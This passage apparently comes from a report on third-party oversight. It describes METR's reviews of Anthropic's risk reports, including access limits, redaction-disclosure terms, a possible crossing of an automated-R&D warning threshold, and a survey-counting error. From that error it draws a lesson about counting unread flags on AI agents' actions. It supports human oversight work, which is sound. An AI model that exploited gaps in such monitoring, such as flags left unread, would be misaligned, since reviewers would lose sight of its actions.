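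Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's account of the monitoring and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

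For a separate review in November, Anthropic gave METR much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Any company that hires an outside reviewer could agree to the same terms, which let readers know when a published review leaves out important evidence.

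An earlier review, by METR (2026) in May, found a simpler problem in Anthropic's evidence for its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since February. A company can make the same mistake with its agents' actions if its software counts an unread flag as cleared. Its reports should give separate totals for flags that reviewers have cleared, flags they have read but not decided on, and flags that nobody has opened.
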